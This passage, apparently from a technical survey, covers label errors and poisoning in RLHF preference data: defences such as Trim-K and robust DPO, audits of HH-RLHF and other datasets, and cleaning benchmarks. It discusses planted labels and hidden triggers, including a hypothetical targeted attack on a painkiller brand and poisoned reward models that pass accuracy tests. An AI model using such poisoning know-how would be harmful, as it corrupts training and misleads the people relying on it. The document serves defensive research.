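Choosing K is also difficult. The researchers ran a targeted attack on 20% of the labels in smaller samples from three datasets, then selected the K that brought the policy closest to the clean one. In eight of nine runs, Trim-K without the penalty did best by removing nothing. If K is lower than the true number of flips, the guarantee no longer applies.

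These attacks were also much larger than most of the earlier ones. When the targeted attack covered only 5% of the labels in the smaller samples, Trim-K with the penalty left the policy about twice as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO did. The researchers didn't test a hidden trigger. A trigger in the prompt accompanies both responses, so it doesn't necessarily increase the difference between them or the impact score.

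### Beyond log-linear policies

The proofs don't cover real language models, which aren't log-linear because training changes how they represent a response as well as the weights applied to that representation. The effect of flipping a label therefore changes during training, and a pair with a low impact score at the start can have a high one later.

The researchers tried a small neural network with eight hidden units on top of fixed descriptions of the SHP responses. Under a targeted attack on 30% of the labels, the distance was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106. The pattern is the same as before, but the network is tiny and only ranks existing responses. It is still unknown whether Trim-K would protect a model that writes its own answers.

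*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) proves a guarantee for another setting, in which a learner receives one comparison at a time. The attacker sees each honest label and can reverse up to $C$ of them. The method gives less weight to comparisons it has little information about, and sets each weight before the label arrives, so the attacker can't gain much from one flip on an unusual pair.

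When the learner aims for the best average result, its total loss after $n$ comparisons is at most roughly proportional to $\sqrt{n} + C$, ignoring logarithms. With 10,000 comparisons, 100 reversed labels ($C = 100$) would add about as much to this limit as ordinary learning does. More data dilutes a fixed number of planted labels but not a fixed share, because with a fixed share $C$ grows in proportion to $n$. The penalty is larger for a learner that tries to avoid the worst outcomes, since an attacker can concentrate on those. Ni and Lai assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they tested the method only in simulations without language models.

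### Demonstrations and incidents

In all five poisoning experiments, the researchers altered public datasets or simulated users' votes, then trained their own copies of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. The experiments show what planted labels could do, but they aren't evidence that anyone has attacked a company's training data.

How feasible an attack is depends on how a company collects its labels. OpenAI's 40 or so contractors for InstructGPT each supplied about 2.5% of the labels on average. That is more than the smallest shares that worked in these experiments, but less than the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed for a general backdoor. However, customers had written most of the prompts, so a contractor would have had little chance to insert a trigger. For HH-RLHF, by contrast, the same person wrote the prompt and judged the responses.

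Some real events resemble parts of these attacks. In the GPT-4o episode, users' votes helped change a widely used model, but OpenAI blamed its own use of the votes, not an attacker. The spammers in Scale AI's projects submitted false work on purpose, but they did it for the pay. Hillel and colleagues told major providers about their attack and note that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

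A company could also train on planted labels without knowing it. The poisoned reward models in Rando and Tramèr and in Baumgärtner et al. were as accurate on ordinary pairs as clean models were, so they would have passed the usual accuracy test.

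## What audits of real datasets have found

In most of the experiments so far, researchers put the errors into the data themselves and knew which labels were wrong. Nobody knows which labels are wrong in a real dataset, so auditors have to estimate how many are. Their estimates for HH-RLHF range from 2% to 44%, mainly because they counted different things.

### One detector, five datasets

Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, on five public datasets.

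| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Labels checked | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | Reddit users | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Cleanlab flags a label when a classifier that wasn't trained on it confidently predicts a different one. Pan and colleagues treat the flagged share as an estimate of the share of wrong labels. If that estimate were right, SHP's labels would be only slightly more accurate than random ones.

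The way they split the data probably explains much of the HH-RLHF figure. The dataset has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half of 321,600, so they seem to have judged each response on its own, as "good" if the annotator chose it and "bad" otherwise. Suppose one prompt asks how to remove a wine stain, and its two responses deserve 9 and 8 out of 10, while another asks how to store basil, and its responses deserve 3 and 2. The annotator correctly picks the 9 and the 3. After the split, the 8 counts as bad and the 3 as good. A sensible classifier would disagree with both of those labels, so the audit would flag two of the four even though both preference labels are right.

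HH-RLHF has many pairs like the one about basil. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 responses that annotators had preferred as less harmful. They found only 11.8% acceptable, meaning the model refused or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had chosen them because the alternative was worse. Those labels can be correct even though the responses are bad examples for a model to imitate.

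SHP has a further problem, because its voters never compared two responses. The dataset infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. According to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), it treats one comment as preferred to another if the first has more votes and hasn't been visible for longer. The second condition stops older comments from winning just because more people saw them. But people vote for comments for many reasons. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that Reddit users favour jokes, while the annotators of HH-RLHF and PRISM don't. A comment can also be preferred to one comment but not to another, so no single label of "good" or "bad" would fit it.

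In the other three datasets, each rating applies to one response, which suits this kind of detector much better. PKU-SafeRLHF's labels also include the severity of the harm in a response, which a classifier can often infer from the text.

### From a flag rate to an error rate

Some flags fall on correct labels, and some wrong labels get no flag. If an auditor knows how often each happens, a standard correction gives the error rate. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, uses it in this form:

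$$e = \frac{q - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Here $q$ is the share of labels the detector flags, TPR is the share of wrong labels it flags, and FPR is the share of correct labels it flags. The next table applies the formula to two of the rates above, using invented values for TPR and FPR because Pan and colleagues don't report them.

| Flag rate | Wrong labels it catches | Correct labels it flags | Implied error rate |
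|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (HH-RLHF) | 80% | 20% | 32% |
| 39% (HH-RLHF) | 60% | 35% | 16% |
| 3.6% (HelpSteer) | 60% | 1% | 4% |
| 3.6% (HelpSteer) | 15% | 1% | 19% |

HelpSteer could therefore have more wrong labels than HH-RLHF, even though its flag rate is less than a tenth as high. To rule this out, an auditor needs a random sample of labels that trusted people have checked. Even then, a weak detector gives a poor estimate. On one set of images, the AI judges in *Hard or Mislabeled?* flagged only 1 of 14 labels that a person had found wrong. The formula gave an error rate of 43%, with a plausible range of 16% to 70%.

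Reversing some labels at random and counting how many the detector catches wouldn't be enough to test it, because detectors catch random flips more easily than patterned errors. One simple detector flags every label that differs from a trained reward model's prediction. In the earlier example datasets, each with 200 wrong labels in 1,000, it would flag 20% of the labels if the errors were random flips, 5% if annotators liked flattery, and none if the attacker had reversed every label about the painkiller. The 50 labels flagged in the flattery dataset would all be correct, because they came from the annotators who resisted the flattery.

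Two detectors can also disagree about the same dataset. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the responses in several datasets with one independent reward model. The model scored the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. Cleanlab had flagged 6.1% of the labels in UltraFeedback and 3.6% in HelpSteer, though the two studies may have used different versions of HelpSteer.

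These results are compatible. If two responses are rated 7.5 and 7.3, neither rating looks odd, but a reward model could easily rank them the other way round. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that near-identical responses account for some of the disagreement. Their reward model agreed more often with a dataset of programming answers, where a missing feature or a syntax error makes the choice clearer.

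### Eight reward models and three people

For each pair of responses in HH-RLHF, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, counted how many of eight reward models gave the higher score to the response the annotator had chosen. All eight models had done well on RewardBench.

| Models that agree with the label | Helpfulness half | Harmlessness half | All pairs |
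|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

The first two rows add up to just over 25% of the dataset, which is the study's best-known result, but they mean different things. If eight models guessed independently, three or fewer would agree with the label on 36% of pairs, so a pair may fall in the second row simply because its two responses are close in quality. All eight would contradict the label on only 0.4% of pairs, so the actual 7.1% needs another explanation, either a wrong label or a preference that the eight models share.

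To find the causes of the disagreement, Yeh and colleagues had three annotators judge 160 pairs again, 40 from each row of the table. The annotators could answer "both are good" or "both are bad" and had to explain each answer. The researchers identified six sources of unreliability from these answers and explanations. The table shows how common each source was in three groups of problem cases.

| Source | All eight models and most new annotators reject the label | Both responses are bad | New annotators disagree |
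|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake by the original annotator | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question of personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses give harmful advice | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses are false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Only the first row consists of clear errors. In one pair that all eight models rejected, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original annotator preferred a response that suggests asking the dog what it needs over one that suggests a dog bed and toys.

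The next three rows mostly describe people who want different things. In the first, someone asking for travel tips might get one response about shopping and another about a zoo. "Different criteria" includes cases where one annotator prefers a direct answer and another a follow-up question. In "different thresholds", annotators see the same strengths and weaknesses but disagree on how much they matter. One might call two weak sets of tips for cooling down equally bad, while another prefers the better-worded set.

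In the last two rows, the original annotators had to choose between two bad responses, and their choice could depend on something trivial. This happened most often in the harmlessness half, which helps explain why the committee agreed with so few labels there. Reward models also have no option to label both responses as bad.

The study's results point to far fewer plain mistakes than its headline suggests. If 64% of the labels that all eight models rejected were plain mistakes, those mistakes would make up 4.6% of HH-RLHF. The true share from this group is probably lower, because the 64% comes only from pairs where most of the new annotators also opposed the label. The other groups may contain further mistakes, and with only 40 pairs per group, all these shares are rough. Like a majority vote, the committee also can't detect a bias it shares with the annotators.

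### Labels that conflict with their neighbours

Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for labels that conflict with those on similar prompts. Their method, in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, has five steps.

1. For each pair, find the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts.
2. Show a language model the pair and measure the probability it gives to the annotator's choice.
3. Measure this again with one of the neighbours, including its label, placed in front as an example. Repeat this for all 15.
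4. Average the changes in log-probability, compare the result with the neighbours' own averages, and flag the pairs that stand out most.
5. Ask a stronger model, the arbitrator, to compare each flagged pair with the neighbour that lowered the probability most, and to decide whether either label is wrong.

Suppose the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 60% at first and 20% after it is shown a neighbour. The log-probability has changed by $\log(0.2/0.6)$, or −1.1, so the neighbour's label counts as evidence against this one. A large positive change is also suspicious, because it usually means that the model gave the recorded choice a very low probability at first and the examples raised it somewhat.

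The name comes from the Shapley value, which divides credit among the members of a group by what each adds to every possible subgroup. With 15 neighbours there are 32,768 subgroups, so Song and colleagues measure only the effect of each neighbour alone. On 200 test cases from HelpSteer2, the shortcut's ranking had an average correlation of 0.66 with a fuller estimate that took 19 times as much computation.

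In the HH-RLHF test set, the method flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs, and the arbitrator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, confirmed 191 errors. About 142 of those errors were in flagged pairs (31.5% of the 450), so the remaining errors, roughly a quarter of the total, must be among the neighbours.

The 191 errors found in the test set are 2.2% of its 8,552 pairs, but that isn't the error rate, because the arbitrator saw only a small part of the set. It faulted 18.4% of a control group of randomly chosen pairs, which is a better guide. If that rate held for the whole test set, there would be about 1,570 errors, and the audit would have found about an eighth of them. In the training set, the arbitrator faulted 32.4% of flagged pairs and 14.9% of random ones.

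These rates depend heavily on the arbitrator. Song and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same test pairs as Gemini. All three models gave the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs, mainly because some called labels wrong more readily than others. At least two models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38, a fifth of the 191 Gemini found. If all three confirmed the same share of errors in random pairs, the 18.4% rate would fall to about 4%.

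Three other models disagreed with about 37% of all the test labels, but with 73% to 83% of those that Gemini had confirmed as errors. Those labels may be wrong, or language models may share preferences that the annotators didn't have. Song and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, and no person rechecked the labels.

They also audited HelpSteer2, looking for top-rated responses that shared a flaw with a similar low-rated response. The arbitrator confirmed a contradiction in 18 of 70 flagged cases and 4 of 70 controls. The flaws included invented citations and wrong dates. The raters may have missed them because the fluent writing impressed them. If so, the same error would recur wherever a false answer is well written.

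### Did repairing the labels help?

During DPO training on HH-RLHF, the model never learned the labels that the arbitrator had faulted. Late in training, it ranked the chosen response higher in only 41% of those pairs, compared with 71% of a clean comparison group. The rest of the data had taught it the opposite preference. Wrong labels would produce this pattern, but so would correct labels from a minority with unusual tastes.

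Song and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B from scratch on several versions of the dataset. In the "repaired" version, they reversed 2,890 labels and deleted 974 pairs in which the arbitrator found fault with both responses. In another, they deleted all 8,344 eligible flagged pairs without using the arbitrator. The table shows how often each model ranked the preferred response higher.

| Test pairs | Original labels | Repaired | Flagged pairs deleted |
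|---|---|---|---|
| All 8,535 usable pairs, original test labels | 68.5% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| 142 pairs whose test label Gemini reversed | 69.0% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The gains are small, at about 44 pairs on the full test set (half a percentage point) and five of 142 pairs in the second row (3.5 points). Each model comes from a single training run. In a further test, the researchers continued training from a shared checkpoint with five random seeds per version. All five repaired runs beat all five original ones on the reversed pairs, by 3.6 points on average, so the effect there is probably real. But Gemini supplied both the repairs to the training labels and the corrected test labels, which favours the repaired version. The version with deletions used no arbitrator in training and still improved, although Gemini considered the labels on 4,969 of the deleted pairs consistent.

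### Six figures for one dataset

Wu reports that participants in the choice-blindness experiment agreed with HH-RLHF's labels only 56.1% of the time. That is below the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators.

| What the auditor counted in HH-RLHF | Share |
|---|---|
| New annotators choose the other response (Wu) | 44% |
| Cleanlab doubts the label of a single response (Pan and colleagues) | 39% |
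| At most three of eight reward models agree (Yeh and colleagues) | 26% |
| Gemini faults a randomly chosen pair (Song and colleagues) | 15% in training data, 18% in test data |
| None of eight reward models agrees (Yeh and colleagues) | 7% |
| Errors found in the test set by flagging and arbitration (Song and colleagues) | 2% |

The first figure includes every close pair and every difference in taste, and it would be 50% if both groups had guessed. The second mostly reflects how hard it is to tell from one response whether an annotator preferred it to another. The last counts only the errors found by one search. The 15% and 18% are the closest to an error rate because they come from random samples and a direct judgement of each pair, but they measure error only by one AI model's standard.

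Some of HH-RLHF's labels are certainly wrong. In *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*, Mauck and Mueller (2023) show a pair in which the user asks how to make a piñata, and the annotator chose a response that only describes what a piñata is over one that gives instructions. Mauck and Mueller found many similar cases but do not report how often they occur.

### An error that no annotator made

GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback and wrote a critique of each. In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the responses by overall score and read the critiques of those with a 10. According to these critiques, most of the responses were useless. *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023) reported that a bug had turned scores of 1 or less into high ones, often a 10.

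A colleague then used a program that classifies text as positive or negative to search for responses with a top score and a negative critique, and found about 1,800. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, so the bug affected around 3% of them. Even this small share could do a lot of damage, because the bug gave the worst responses the highest scores and so reversed the clearest preferences. Asking GPT-4 to judge the responses again wouldn't have explained the problem, because its original judgement was right.

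Argilla stopped using the overall score and instead averaged GPT-4's separate ratings for each response. According to the project's notes by dvilasuero, this switch changed the chosen response in about 50% of cases. Most of those changes must come from using a different measure, so Wu overstates the bug's effect by writing that correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. It is unclear from the notes which measure would work better with the bug fixed.

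Even without a bug, someone has to choose how to turn ratings into preference labels. UltraFeedback rates helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, but a widely used version keeps only one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, a single preference label has to favour one of them. Anyone who sees only the label can't tell that the two conflicted.

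### Which failures a dataset can reveal

Argilla could find the bug because UltraFeedback kept the critiques next to the scores. Each HH-RLHF entry contains only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, so auditors must check the label against the text alone.

The text does show which features annotators favour. Movva and colleagues find them automatically, without deciding in advance what to look for. Their method breaks a model's internal representation of the responses into features that people can describe, then tests which ones predict the annotators' choices. They found, for example, that LMArena users tend to vote against refusals. This could be a bias or a reasonable objection to needless refusals, depending on the standard for a correct label, which isn't in the data.

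The other kinds of failure leave traces only if the developer records more than the text and the label.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items judged by the same person | Random flips and context-dependent inconsistency | Whether the person slipped or had no settled view |
| Several annotators per pair | Close pairs and pairs that divide people | Any bias that all of them share |
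| Annotator identities | Low effort, lasting differences in taste, one account that labels a topic oddly | Whether a lasting difference is an error |
| Display order | A habit of picking one side | Effects of wording and question format |
| Timestamps | Fatigue and rushed work | Whether the later pairs were harder, unless the queue was in random order |
| A trusted subset | Shared biases and the overall error rate | Planted labels that are rare |

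Several of these records are useful only in combination. Repeated items, for example, help only if the auditor knows which annotator gave each label. A number for each annotator is enough, so the developer doesn't have to publish names. The auditor also can't learn much about fatigue from timestamps unless they can follow one annotator through a session.

Popular datasets differ a great deal in what they include.

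| Dataset | Published besides the text and the preference or score |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Only whether the pair is about helpfulness or harmlessness |
| SHP | Vote totals and the times when users posted the comments |
| UltraFeedback | AI ratings of four qualities and a written critique |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, type and severity of harm |
| HelpSteer2 | Several people's scores for each response |
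| MultiPref | Four annotators' verdicts on each pair, with annotator identities |
| PRISM | Participant identities |
| Chatbot Arena | Anonymous voter identities, voting times and the side each response was on |

SHP's timestamps show when people wrote comments, not when others voted on them, so researchers can't use them to tell whether voters were tired. The extra records in HelpSteer2, MultiPref and PRISM made possible the earlier studies of disagreement and inconsistency, though planned repeats seem to be rare.

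A trusted subset can expose shared biases only if its labels come from people who work differently from the annotators. It also has to be a random sample to give an overall error rate. If about 15% of labels are wrong, checking roughly 550 pairs is enough to estimate the rate to within 3 percentage points.

An auditor checking the same 550 pairs would probably not find a hidden trigger. If an attacker had planted 0.5% of the labels, the sample would contain two or three of them among some 80 ordinary errors, and the auditor would have no reason to notice that they share a word. An auditor who suspects a topic can do much better by sampling only from it. In the painkiller example, even ten random pairs about the brand would expose the attack, because all ten labels would be wrong.

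## Which defence works against which failure

Every defence against wrong labels assumes something about how the labels went wrong. If that assumption is wrong, the defence may do nothing or add to the damage.

| Defence | Random flips | Shared bias | Planted labels | Context-dependent answers | Fatigue and low effort | Diverging preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss correction with one flip rate | Experiment | Harmful (tested) | Harmful (tested) | Theory | Theory | Harmful (argued) |
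| Pair weighting | Experiment | Harmful (argued) | Theory | Untested | Untested | Harmful (argued) |
| Trimming | Mixed | Untested | Mixed | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Feature penalties | Untested | Experiment | Untested | Untested | Untested | Harmful (argued) |
| Reliability models | Theory | Harmful (argued) | Untested | Untested | Experiment | Harmful (argued) |
| Distributional rewards | Untested | Untested | Untested | Experiment | Untested | Experiment |
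| Better elicitation | Theory | Theory | Theory | Experiment | Experiment | Theory |
| Data cleaning | Experiment | Harmful (argued) | Mixed | Untested | Untested | Harmful (argued) |

"Experiment" means a test with real models or annotators supported the defence. "Theory" means the defence rests on an argument, a proof or a simulation without a language model. "Mixed" means some tests supported the defence and others didn't. "Harmful" means the defence can make that failure worse. "Untested" means none of the studies named so far tried that defence against that failure, though others may have.

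Some of these marks are more favourable than the evidence warrants. The marks for reliability models rest on results from faces and reading passages, and those for screening for careless workers rest on image tasks. Distributional rewards identify only some of the pairs people disagree on. Trim-K, the trimming method, improved results under one attack but worsened them under another.

Assuming a single flip rate can make a reward model less accurate when the chance of error varies from pair to pair. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated flips whose probability differed between responses, and kept 5% of the labels clean to estimate those probabilities. On HelpSteer, the reward model explained 34% of the variation in the correct labels when each response had its own estimate, and 10% when all shared one rate. The gap was smaller on UltraFeedback, at 48% and 42%.

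Pair weighting can also deal with ties. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each label as a mixture of correct, reversed and tied. When 30% of the training pairs were exact ties, its method won 68.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO trained on the same data, up from 58.3% without added ties. On MultiPref, however, the average weight for "tied" was only slightly higher on pairs that divided the annotators (0.090) than on unanimous pairs (0.081). The method uses the policy's own margins to assess labels, and Cho and colleagues warn that these can mislead when the policy and its starting model share a systematic error.

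For shared biases, the best-supported defence is to penalise a named feature. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adds a term for each annotator's bias towards a feature that the developer chooses in advance. On data with planted biases, DPO raised the share of responses with the favoured feature from about half to 96%, and BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that rise. With MultiPref's real annotators, BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO added. But MultiPref's annotators disagree most often about length, so the same term could override users who want long answers.

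### Cleaning without knowing the kind of error

Many teams clean their data before they know what is wrong with it. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They cleaned four datasets with each method, trained Llama-3-8B on the result with DPO, and scored the trained model's answers with a separate reward model.

Some methods find suspect pairs by using GPT-4o or a committee of six public reward models to judge whether the rejected response is better. Others train eight reward models on the dataset itself and treat the pairs with the smallest margins as suspect. A third group uses "prompt fit", a measure of how much the prompt helps a language model to predict the response, or keeps 6,000 prompts for their complexity or variety.

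The table gives the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

| Suspect pairs | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o rejects the label | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o rejects the label | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Smallest margins | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
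| Smallest margins | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Whole committee rejects the label | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Whole committee rejects the label | Flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Most of the committee rejects the label | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of the committee rejects the label | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Smallest gap in prompt fit | Remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
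| Smallest gap in prompt fit | Flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |
| Extreme prompt fit | Remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Less complex prompts | Remove | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Less varied prompts | Remove | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

The model scored lower than with no cleaning in 30 of the 52 combinations of cleaning method and dataset. Three methods lowered the score on all four datasets. Only one method raised it on all four, by removing the pairs whose label most of the committee rejected.

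Removing suspect pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that most of the committee had rejected and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings or requests for product descriptions with no product data. Flipping a label can't repair a poor prompt, and some of the rejected labels were right, so flipping them would add errors.

A rough calculation shows how much the value of cleaning depends on the accuracy of the flags. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 120 of them along with some correct ones. The earlier rule for random flips gives the number of error-free labels that each cleaned dataset is worth.

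| Treatment | 300 flags, 40% of them right | 150 flags, 80% of them right |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the data alone | 360 | 360 |
| Remove the flagged pairs | 417 | 560 |
| Flip the flagged labels | 230 | 608 |

The two treatments break even here when about 70% of the flags are right. With poor flags, flipping is worse than doing nothing.

On every dataset, removing pairs by the committee's majority vote also worked better than removing them by GPT-4o's judgment alone. When both responses are harmful, a single judge still has to pick one, so it keeps the pair about half the time. A committee tends to split on such pairs, so it is more likely to remove them. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because another reward model scored the results. When GPT-4o compared answers instead, it slightly preferred the result of its own cleaning on UltraFeedback.

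One result is hard to explain by label errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that the whole committee rejected halved the score, while removing those pairs along with others that most of the committee rejected raised the score by a third. Perhaps training varied a lot between runs, or scores on this dataset depend on something other than wrong labels.

Yeh and Li also report how often GPT-4o judged the cleaned model's answer at least as good as the uncleaned model's. These rates make the cleaning methods look better than they are, because ties count as successes, so two equally good models would score above 50%. Removing pairs by the gap in prompt fit reached 73% on HH-RLHF even though the average score fell.

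They say removing 20% to 30% of pairs works best, but the average scores don't clearly show this. Across two methods and four datasets, the best share to remove was 10% in four of the eight cases, 20% in one, 30% in two and 40% in one.

Majority removal also worked with other training algorithms, raising the score in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. It was less reliable with other base models. All four improved on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but they improved in only three of the eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

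Robust DPO scored below ordinary DPO on all four uncleaned datasets. Even with majority removal, it scored below ordinary DPO trained on uncleaned data. Robust DPO assumes that labels are flipped at random at a known rate, which is probably a poor description of the errors in these labels.

### What people add to AI curation

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how much human checking adds when AI does most of the curation. They started from a reward model trained on a small filtered dataset and added pairs curated in different ways. They averaged the scores over several reward-model benchmarks.

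Curation by AI judges alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar pairs that people had already labelled added another 0.9 points.

The benefit of human labels depended on how people worked.

| What annotators had | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, with AI-written notes and guidelines for each pair | 72.1 |
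| The same, with a full checking protocol and outside tools | 74.2 |

Annotators using the full protocol had to check factual claims with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. Each group of labels covered a different set of pairs, and before the experiment these sets had produced models up to 0.6 points apart. The 0.4-point gain from plain human labels could therefore be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that. Such tools should help most with errors that annotators share because they lack the same knowledge, although the experiment didn't measure biases separately.

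More data didn't make up for a lack of curation. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on the starting model. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

Liu and colleagues also gained from flipping the labels of pairs that their curation had rejected, whereas flipping usually hurt in PrefCleanBench. Their curation may have identified wrong labels more accurately because it was guided by human labels. The difference in what was measured could also explain the results, since Liu and colleagues tested reward models and PrefCleanBench tested the answers of trained policies. Liu and colleagues' largest gain, from 85.8 to 88.6, came from a model trained with more data as well as flipped labels.

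### A flip-rate correction applied to a shared bias

Suppose annotators choose the longer of two responses 70% of the time, even though the longer one is no better. A developer assumes the disagreement comes from random label flips and sets the flip rate to 20%. Robust DPO then trains the model to prefer the longer response 83% of the time. With the same setting, label smoothing moves the preference toward 50% instead, to 62%.

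In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) tested this mismatch by training Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback with added labels that favoured much longer responses. Their own method learns the bias from a small separate dataset and subtracts it. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with those of the model before preference training.

| Method | Length in tokens, 30% biased labels | Win rate | Length in tokens, 50% biased labels | Win rate |
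|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 407 | 36% | 418 | 35% |
| Robust DPO | 450 | 57% | 472 | 58% |
| Label smoothing | 366 | 34% | 361 | 29% |
| Bias subtraction | 363 | 49% | 352 | 46% |

The lengths come out in the predicted order. Robust DPO made the answers longer than ordinary DPO did, and smoothing made them shorter.

Yet robust DPO also had the highest win rate. GPT-4 may simply rate long answers higher. The answers may also have been better, because the correction strengthens every preference that most labels reflect, including the good ones. A developer who looked only at the win rate would choose robust DPO, the most biased of the four models.

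When label errors depend on features of the response pair, the correction helps until the errors become too common. The table shows results from Xu and colleagues for Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, where the label flips depended on features such as length.

| Labels flipped | DPO accuracy | Robust DPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% |

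At 40%, robust DPO did slightly worse than guessing. The method with a separate estimate for each pair still reached 70.8%.

### A majority filter applied to diverging preferences

In the earlier example, 60% of users always want a short answer and 40% always want a long one. Five annotators drawn from these users label each pair without error, but the developer treats their disagreement as a sign of bad data.

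| What the developer does | Pairs kept | Remaining labels that favour the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every label | 100% | 60% |
| Replaces the five labels with the majority's | 100% | 68% |
| Keeps only unanimous pairs | 9% | 88% |
| Removes annotators who match the majority less than 75% of the time | Nearly all | 100% |

The last filter can remove annotators for their preferences, though it looks like ordinary quality control. Annotators who want short answers match the majority on 82% of pairs, and those who want long ones match it on 52%. A 75% agreement threshold therefore removes everyone in the second group, however careful they are.

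Experiments have tested only part of this mismatch. Zhang and colleagues found that when annotators disagreed about a pair of answers, a reward model trained on majority verdicts favoured one answer more strongly than a model trained on every label. They didn't measure whether users in the minority then got worse answers. PrefCleanBench couldn't have shown this either, because it scores all answers by one standard, so a method that removed every label from a minority could still do well on it.

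Ghafouri and colleagues would check an annotator's consistency first. They recommend excluding or giving less weight to answers from people with no preference, and keeping consistent preferences for methods that can represent several groups. Both groups in the example would pass a repeat test, but so would an annotator who misreads the instructions in the same way every time.

### An AI judge that shares the annotators' bias

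In the earlier flattery dataset, the worse response flatters the user in 250 pairs, and 200 of those pairs are mislabelled. Suppose a developer cleans the labels with an AI judge that picks the flattering response 90% of the time, whatever the annotator chose.

The judge rejects 20 of the 200 wrong labels and 45 of the 50 correct ones. Flipping the rejected labels raises the share of wrong labels from 80% to 90%. Removing the rejected pairs instead leaves 180 wrong labels and 5 correct ones, which raises the share to 97%. If the judge picked the flattering answer half the time, removal would leave the share unchanged on average. Removal would lower the share only if the judge picked the flattering answer less often than that.

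A committee of reward models helps if its members have different biases. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. PrefCleanBench drew its committee from that leaderboard, so its six votes may have provided much less information than six independent votes would.

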